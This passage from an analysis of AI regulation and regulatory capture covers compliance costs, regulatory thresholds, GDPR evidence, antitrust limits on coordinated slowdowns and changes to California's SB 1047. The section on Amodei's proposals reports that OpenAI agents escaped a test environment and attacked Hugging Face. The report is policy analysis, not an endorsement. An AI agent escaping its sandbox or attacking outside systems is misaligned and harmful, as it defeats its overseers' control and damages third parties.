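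BIS expected the survey to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calculates that this comes to 333 hours per company. At about $100 an hour, the wage that economists working for California assumed for lawyers, each company would spend roughly $33,000 a year.

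The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told BIS that the estimate was much too low. They had an interest in saying so, but they may have been right. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, put the annual cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 for each company. Her business has little to do with frontier AI, and even her upper figure is only 0.16 per cent of $500 million in revenue.

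Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, and he takes the results as a sign that officials underestimate compliance costs. But chatbot estimates are weak evidence, and for the BIS rule, one was below the official figure and another was only slightly above it.

Official estimates are unreliable too. Rinehart cites a review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. BIS could not check its own estimate against a year of quarterly filings, because President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. That estimate also covered only reporting. A law that required new safety tests, stronger security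 or a third-party audit would cost more, which the $5 million in the example above allows for.

California's estimate for its new privacy rules treats the cost of a risk assessment as fixed. Economists commissioned by the state assumed that an assessment would take each business 120 hours in the first year, at a cost of $6,768, whatever its size. The rules cover thousands of ordinary businesses, so the figure is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay.

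### Where a rule draws the line

Legislators can choose which developers pay to comply by choosing what triggers the rule. A hypothetical open-weight developer with wealthy investors spends $300 million a year on computing, trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and gives it away. Its revenue is $40 million.

| Trigger | Does it catch this developer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | No, unless affiliated companies push it over the line | Ignores what the company builds |
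| Training computation above 10^26 operations | Yes | Goes out of date |
| Licence for the most powerful models | Yes, if its model qualifies | Lets officials block entry |
| Annual spending on AI research or computing | Yes, if the line is below $300 million | Misses capable models built cheaply |

California's SB 53 combines the first two triggers. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the law's most significant duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The hypothetical developer would therefore escape these duties, even if its model were as dangerous as a competitor's. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large technology company cannot avoid the duties by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary.

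A compute threshold follows the model more closely, but as it ages it can burden companies that pose little risk and exempt companies that pose a great deal. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the frontier moves so quickly that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Better methods also allow developers to build capable models with less computation. Ball points out that thresholds designed before reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run, would have missed some systems that were plainly at the frontier.

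Lawmakers have tried to close both gaps. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that California counts the computation used in later modifications toward a model's total. The version of New York's RAISE Act in the same comparison also covered smaller models derived from large ones, but only if the developer spent at least $100 million on computing. The hypothetical open-weight developer would have been covered under that spending test.

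Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate the company instead of the model. The rules could apply to companies whose total annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing, exceeds a threshold, which they expect would cover five to ten American firms. The rules could then address risks that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system. A spending threshold also limits the harm to competition, because the law applies only to companies that already spend heavily. For the hypothetical developer, a $5 million compliance cost would be less than 2 per cent of its computing budget.

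A licence is the strictest of the four triggers because a company needs permission before it acts, while the others impose duties on companies that are already free to compete. The Civil Aeronautics Board used its power to refuse permission to keep out new airlines. An AI licensing agency could grant licences far more readily, but incumbents would have much more to gain from influencing it than from influencing a reporting rule.

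Companies have a stake in each of these choices. An incumbent that sells access to its models would prefer a trigger that covers open-weight competitors, while open-weight developers would prefer a revenue test. How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier and partly on whether the duties extend to what users do with a model.

### Evidence from the EU's privacy law

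The best measurements of how a broad compliance burden affects competition come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. The GDPR limits what companies may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. They visited each site as if from France and recorded which outside vendors it used for advertising, audience measurement and other services. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors, and concentration in the vendor market had risen by 17 per cent. Three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the enforcement deadline, which makes an unrelated cause unlikely.

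Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms, because websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer a large vendor because it offers a better product or a lower legal risk. This preference is a second way a rule can favour incumbents, even if small vendors can afford to comply. A bank choosing an AI supplier under a new safety law might prefer a large one for the same reasons.

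By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, however, concentration rose by 25.3 per cent at first and was still 6.3 per cent higher at the end of the year. The overall reversal is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing for years, the study had no clean control group, and regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have found ways to comply while using more vendors, or noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. The data cover market shares, not prices, so they do not show whether websites ended up paying more.

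Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues found a similar result in a study of more than 110,000 websites over 18 months. Concentration rose and most vendors lost market share. Websites that served people outside the EU also reduced their connections to vendors, although the law did not apply to them.

The effect on new products was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues analysed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. They start from a simple model of a developer's decision. Before the GDPR, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue *r* is greater than the development cost *C*₀. The law raises that cost to *C*₁ and reduces revenue by *Δ*, so the developer now launches only if

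*r* − *Δ* > *C*₁

The owner of an existing app has already paid to develop it and knows what it earns, so they only have to decide whether its future revenue justifies the cost of complying with the law. Apps that earn little should therefore disappear when the law takes effect, while new launches can fall as soon as developers know the law is coming.

More than a third of available apps left the store, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as steeply, so the missing apps included some that people would have used. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching one. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the value consumers get from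 apps by 32 per cent.

That last figure depends on the structure of the study's economic model and leaves out what users gain from better privacy. The researchers also struggled to find unaffected apps for comparison because the law reached developers everywhere. The study appeared as a working paper without peer review.

Effects on company-wide costs look much smaller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 per cent and production costs rose by 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. It describes the heavier burden on small firms as the more robust finding. It proposes reserving the strictest duties for the largest companies, as India's data protection law allows.

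The GDPR evidence shows that compliance costs can protect incumbents. However, it transfers poorly to a law like SB 53, because the GDPR applied to one-person app businesses as well as to Google. SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million exempts almost every company that resembles the app developers who gave up. The three-part test also requires evidence that Google influenced the law, and a rise in its market share doesn't show that.

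### The 2023 licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" in reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI (O'Brien, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, 2023). He proposed an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke those licences (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and was well ahead of most potential competitors.

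Some experts welcomed the idea, but others saw an attempt to close the market. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that OpenAI and Google could use such rules to slow competitors that lack the money or lawyers to comply. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, made a similar point to the Washington Examiner and added that licensing could severely limit open-source developers, who were catching up with the leading companies. A critic quoted by DP Tribune argued that even if Altman's intentions were "purely noble", companies the size of IBM, which also asked for regulation at the hearing, could use a licensing system to hold back smaller ones.

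Altman later replied that "regulatory capture is bad" and that the rules should exempt models below a threshold, including those of small start-ups and open-source projects. This answers the objection about small start-ups, at least if the threshold keeps up with the technology. But a challenger that reaches the threshold would still need permission from an agency that OpenAI already knew how to deal with.

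Congress did not create the agency, so no rule changed and the proposal fails the second part of the test. OpenAI later changed its position. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to shut out competitors, it would have had little reason to lose interest while competition was increasing. But it may have decided that light rules would benefit it more than a barrier, or it may have adapted to a new administration that opposed strict regulation. In 2026, leading developers discussed slowing down together, which raises a different competition problem.

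### Is AI safety unusually open to this kind of capture?

Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety rules are prone to capture. This is plausible because the worst outcomes these rules are meant to prevent have not happened, so legislators cannot check whether a costly duty does any good against a record of past disasters, as an airline regulator can by counting crashes. Officials also depend on developers for facts about the risks. Leach cites a related argument by Schneider that industry gains undue influence when people believe that only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it.

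Public concern can also give politicians a moral justification for strict rules, as the Baptists did in Yandle's example. The R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25 per cent rated the benefits as high.

Yet uncertainty about the risks can weaken rules as easily as it can tighten them. A company that wants to avoid legal duties can call the danger speculative, and officials who rely on its information will find it hard to object. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules more than excessive regulation. Metcalf's argument gives good reason to examine any rule that an incumbent supports, but it does not show that industry influence is more likely to produce strict rules than weak ones.

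Supporters of regulation reply that thresholds can remove most of the burden from small companies, and that a reduction in public risk can be worth more than the remaining loss of competition. Brookings argues that the high fixed costs of developing AI already limit the market to a few firms, and that those firms give too little weight to safety because much of the harm would fall on others. If so, a market without safety rules would still be concentrated and also less safe. Lawfare complains that building an apartment block involves more public oversight than building a frontier model.

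This second reply depends on how much the rule reduces risk. Suppose, for illustration, that weaker competition costs the public $1 billion a year and that the rule is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $500 billion. Leaving other costs aside, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If it lowers the probability further, it benefits the public even if an incumbent lobbied for it, a case Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. A rule that only adds paperwork and doesn't reduce the risk is a net loss, however little it weakens competition. The disagreement over strict rules is largely about how much they lower the probability of disaster, which nobody has measured.

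Economic models suggest that a rule's design matters as much as its strictness. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that moderate regulation always helps if firms are already investing something in safety, but that an overly strict rule can drive an AI model's provider out of the market. This result assumes that regulators can run effective audits backed by large fines, which would be hard for a new agency.

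*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Badly designed minimum requirements can make the final product less safe, because the first company cuts its own safety work and relies on what the law requires of the second. Better-designed rules can make the product safer and leave both companies better off. In practice, the first company is often a large developer, and the second may be a small business. A law that puts the main duties on the small business would then favour the incumbent by sparing it the cost of compliance and letting it spend less on safety.

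## Agreements to slow AI development: safety measure or cartel

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to jointly slow the development of more capable models, arguing that safety work could no longer keep up. Critics answered that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are a cartel, and that a law enforcing such an agreement would be regulatory capture. An agreement could be both a safety measure and a cartel, since a slowdown that reduces a danger may also protect the companies that take part.

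### Why the law forbids agreements to limit output

A cartel makes money by producing less. Suppose two companies make a product for $6 a unit and sell it for $10. Each sells 50 units and earns $200. If they agree to sell only 40 units each, the scarcity raises the price to $12. Each company then earns $240, while customers pay more and get less. Either company could earn still more by cheating. If it went back to 50 units and the price settled at $11, it would earn $250. A cartel therefore needs a way to check on its members.

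In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are the standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

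Safety has been a poor defence against antitrust claims. An American engineers' association banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with a monitored AI pause that begins when a model fails a safety test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developer. Few company lawyers would want to rely on that, because private plaintiffs can claim triple damages and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

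A slowdown could also bring developers some of the benefits of a cartel. They spend heavily on models that competitors may overtake within months. If everyone slowed down, each model would earn money for longer and each company could put off the cost of training the next one, while customers waited for better products. Unlike the two companies in the example, though, developers could still compete on price and sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each player does better by defecting. Cartel members are in the same position, so the difficulty of slowing down unilaterally does not show whether an agreement is for safety or for profit.

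The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how companies arrange it. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any model that fails. Other developers would then pause similar work until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications and penalties for defectors that make a pause effective are also the evidence a court would use to find an illegal agreement.

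Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's advice to companies, says that existing law on joint research gives only partial protection from antitrust claims. A court would view companies that jointly paid for safety research but set their own timetables very differently from companies that agreed to slow down. Congress could avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown itself, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead prefers that solution, though he considers it unlikely soon, and he opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies.

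### Amodei's proposals

Agreements to slow AI development had support inside the industry before any chief executive published a plan. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to back international work on tools for slowing development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement did not call for a pause, and its signatories disagreed about what should follow. One Google employee who signed it said that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

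On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this had made progress much faster since about the summer. Second, in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

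His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

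Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and needed government support. A footnote quoted by Holland & Knight mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for a waiver. That is partly fair, but Amodei offered mediation as an alternative, and the method he called most effective, regulation of all US frontier companies, would need no waiver.

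The other leading developers responded within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI called independent evaluators "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down. Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, because it sells the chips on which developers train their models.

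On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an "early outline" of federal legislation. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build later ones, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to its own models, with an exception for safety research.

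### The charge of capture

In August, David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) countered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's reply to the September essay was more specific, and Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes it at length.

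Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and claim that their lead is growing. He argued that if their unreleased models are frightening, they can stop work on them today without anyone's permission. Instead, he wrote, they are asking for a suspension of antitrust law so they can "form a cartel", a regulatory approval process that would override product liability, and evaluators who would police competitors that have not even reached the frontier. He added that caution is good business after the Hugging Face attack, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose a developer to huge claims.

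Other critics also point to financial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it proposed a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. An industry-wide limit could make its lead look safer to those investors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that cheaper open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies that sell access to closed ones, and that heavy regulation would hold back these challengers. In the November debate, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam complained that the plan gives officials a kill switch with no safeguard against misuse. He also said that regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers.

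This suspicion extends beyond opponents of regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but supports safety talks under a different structure. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Amodei gave his critics material by writing that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

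Some of Sacks's points are weaker than they look. He tells the two companies to slow down without an exemption, but also to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Either company may stop on its own, but section 1 covers an agreement between them. Altman also undercut the claim that an exemption was a condition of cooperation. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before dealing with safety.

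Amodei's later proposals also do not match the charge about liability. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed. A company using regulation to protect itself would more likely ask for limits on what states can require and for protection from lawsuits.

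### METR's independence

An evaluator with access to every frontier developer would learn a lot about all of them, so its loyalties matter. Sacks says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports more specifically that METR gets part of its funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It also notes that METR claims to take no money from AI companies.

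These details come from opponents of the plan and remain unconfirmed. They should be checked against METR's funding and conflict-of-interest statements, especially for the size of any such grants and whether staff with personal ties to Anthropic may evaluate its models. If the details are accurate, METR and Anthropic are indirectly connected through a funder. An evaluator should disclose such a connection, but it does not show that Anthropic can influence METR's findings. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack does not show whether Anthropic has that influence either, because the company under investigation was Anthropic's main competitor.

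The American Conservative also says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture's dependence would be more direct than any critics allege of METR, and earning $200 million a year from Anthropic would give it a strong reason not to displease the company.

An independent evaluator would still need enforcement power. Amodei compared his proposal to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them, and METR cannot fine anyone. A public body could have that authority, but it would need money and staff. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of the September debate, refers to METR's "monopoly on trust" and to the $10 million available to CAISI, the US government's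 AI testing centre.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

A company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, so a measure can protect its lead only if it also binds the companies behind it. The proposals differ greatly in how far they would do this.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Likely effect on a leader's position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model | Anthropic | Its lead shrinks by up to six weeks |
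| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Its lead shrinks by some days with each new model |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Some cost and exposure that others avoid |
| Joint limits among companies | Those that agree | Protected from one another, exposed to everyone else |
| A US law for all frontier developers | US companies above the threshold | Largely protected at home, exposed to foreign competitors |
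| An agreement with China | Developers in both countries | Largely protected, if each side can verify the other's compliance |

How much protection a waiting period gives depends on how useful new models are for research. If a new model lets a company's researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days, since it can carry on with the old model in the meantime. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic's own 14-day rule costs it about five days, while a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would cost 20 to 30. If research became three times as fast, the legal wait would cost 40 to 60 days. The rule therefore bites harder as AI takes over more of the work, which is its purpose. A company would find it expensive to adopt alone.

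Which models have to wait matters just as much. Anthropic's rule covers only new models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied this rule, a follower whose model only equalled the leader's would not have to wait, and the law would help it catch up. If every frontier developer had to wait, the gaps between them would change much less.

If recursive self-improvement is widening the leaders' lead, as Sacks says they claim, a speed limit would restrict the process that lets them pull away. The rule would therefore hurt a company that expected to extend its lead, though it would suit one that feared losing it.

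Whether the charge about open-weight models holds depends on who has to comply. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published in June, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A law with these thresholds would exempt an open-weight developer with revenue of $40 million and a research budget of $300 million, but it would bind Google, Meta and other large competitors. It could preserve the order among the richest companies but would do little to protect them from small, low-cost ones.

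Chinese developers are harder to bring into an agreement, and Amodei wants export controls to keep them behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers might slow somewhat too, even without an agreement, because they save time by learning from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn so much from those models. It predicts that limits on American computing power or automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, American companies can slow down more than they usually admit without losing their lead.

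### The developers' own pauses

Companies can show they are sincere by accepting a disadvantage before their competitors do. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and work on Astra, its next-generation model. It later put off its stock-market listing for the year while it worked on safety, according to AP. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, suspended some of their riskier training environments.

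These steps are weak evidence of motive, because a company that has just lost control of its agents has a strong commercial reason to stop and find out why. They also did not keep new products off the market for long. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that both companies released new frontier models in September, and that no supporter of pacing had named a model it would delay. Vance, the US vice president, said the industry's requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

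Anthropic's next step is harder to explain as self-interest. In November it put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Google had not slowed down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour by the standard Sacks had set when he wrote that if the companies did not slow down by themselves, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

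Anthropic's delay in starting training counts for less than a public commitment made in advance would have. Outsiders cannot check when the company would otherwise have started, and it had just released a new frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Karpf had already remarked that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the listing.

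### Are the proposals too weak?

People who take the dangers most seriously tend to worry less about a cartel than about ineffective rules. Zvi supports risk assessments and outside testing, but sees no sign yet that either would force a reluctant developer to do anything. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its real decisions. If a company that favours regulation treats a legal duty this way, one that opposes regulation could do the same. He also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

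Some suggestions for pacing rules address both worries. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers or create an apparatus that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. Voluntary slowdowns tend to fail the first requirement, and an agency with wide discretion over who may train a model could fail the second. A waiting period fixed in law and applied to every frontier developer comes closer to meeting both.

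The clearest record of an attempt to influence legislation involves a proposal for weaker rules. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked. Zvi's *AI #191* describes it as similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. If Congress had adopted the draft in place of a stronger bill that could have passed, the public might have lost protection. That would have been close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, not the cartel that Sacks described.

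So far the cartel charge fails the second part of the three-part test, because no rule has changed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the accord he and the companies signed in September is voluntary. When Amodei published his second essay, the waiting period was still a proposal to Congress.

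## How state safety bills changed between draft and law

Legislatures publish each version of a bill, and companies often request changes in letters. Comparing the letters with the versions shows which requests legislators granted or refused, which is better evidence of influence than a lobbying budget. The fullest record is for California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Three later laws reuse parts of it: California's SB 53 (2025), New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025 and amended in 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (2026).

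### SB 1047 before and after the amendments

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million. The state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1.

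The analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in June. Developers would have to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Frontier Model Division would review their certifications, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general on violations.

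On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support this version of the bill but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. It wanted developers to publish a safety plan but decide its contents themselves. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a company whose poor plan had contributed to the harm would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

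Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares the June version with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Its last column lists what Anthropic asked for in July.

| Provision | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No Division; an existing agency takes over some of its powers, under a nine-member board | Abolish the Division |
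| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the safety plan | Make the plan's quality a factor |
| Fines before any harm | Possible | Only for an imminent threat to public safety | Narrow sharply |
| Perjury | Applies to false certifications | Removed | Remove |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Removed | Remove |
| Adapting someone else's large model | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if it also costs over $10 million | Cover only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater |
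| Outside audit | From 2028 | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Allow 15 days |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Required | Remove |

The August amendments also made the bill stricter in places. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The state would now write binding rules for auditors and could fine those who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the Division. But the final bill dropped the June version's requirement for a certificate from an accredited auditor before a model's release.

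### Did Anthropic's letter weaken the bill?

SB 1047 lost most of its fines for violations that had not yet caused harm. This is the bill's best candidate for capture, because a company asked for it in writing and the text changed 23 days later. Wiener acknowledged the connection in Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, which quotes him as saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

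Wiener granted two of Anthropic's six main requests in full, on uniform prices and on the quality of the safety plan. He granted two in part, abolishing the Division but keeping some of its powers, and limiting fines but not court orders. He kept the identity checks and most of the whistleblower protections that Anthropic wanted to narrow. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

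Anthropic was probably an important cause of the amendments, but not the only one. Abolishing the Division might have appealed to an appropriations committee because it would save the state money, but the June version already let the Division charge developers fees to cover its costs. Legislators had also been changing the Division's design before Anthropic wrote. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* places it in the Department of Technology, and by June it had moved to another agency. Calvin attributes its removal to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Wiener also needed votes, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the changes made the bill more likely to pass the Assembly, although some people thought they weakened it.

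It is harder to tell whether removing fines before harm would have hurt the public. The state would have had to wait for damage or an imminent threat before penalising a careless developer. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing, while the bill's critical harms started at $500 million. Courts could also award damages, but a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

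Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency might enforce the wrong ones. Less than a year earlier, the company had written the industry's first plan of this kind, and it found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product. That is a good reason for flexible rules, though such rules also suited a company that preferred to write its own. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither version took effect and the amendment itself did the public no harm. The case meets the first two parts of the three-part test but not the third.

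### What the other companies wanted

The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June letter in which Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties on open-source providers. Meta also argued that holding developers liable for scenarios they could not prevent would discourage them from releasing models openly, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a blog's copy of what appears to be a political newsletter. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint says Google had also sent Wiener a letter expressing concerns.

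Meta and Anthropic disagreed on the most important point, the role of liability. Anthropic wanted liability after a catastrophe to replace most of the state's enforcement before one. Meta faced much more risk from liability for misuse because it developed open-weight models.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote on 2 August that the bill would burden start-ups and favour closed models over open ones. It objected to the perjury clause because executives would have to swear to vague predictions about risk, and their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger. The criticism was fair, and Wiener removed the clause two weeks later.

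The firm overstated the bill's reach elsewhere in the letter. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the June version defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or adapted one with a large amount of computation, so a start-up making small changes would not have qualified. The firm also counted at least three existing models as above the threshold for adapted models, but its examples had used that much computation in their original training, which the threshold did not measure. The firm was right that the threshold had no minimum cost, and the August amendments added one of $10 million that no agency could change. That amendment protected start-ups and open-source developers, which made entry easier.

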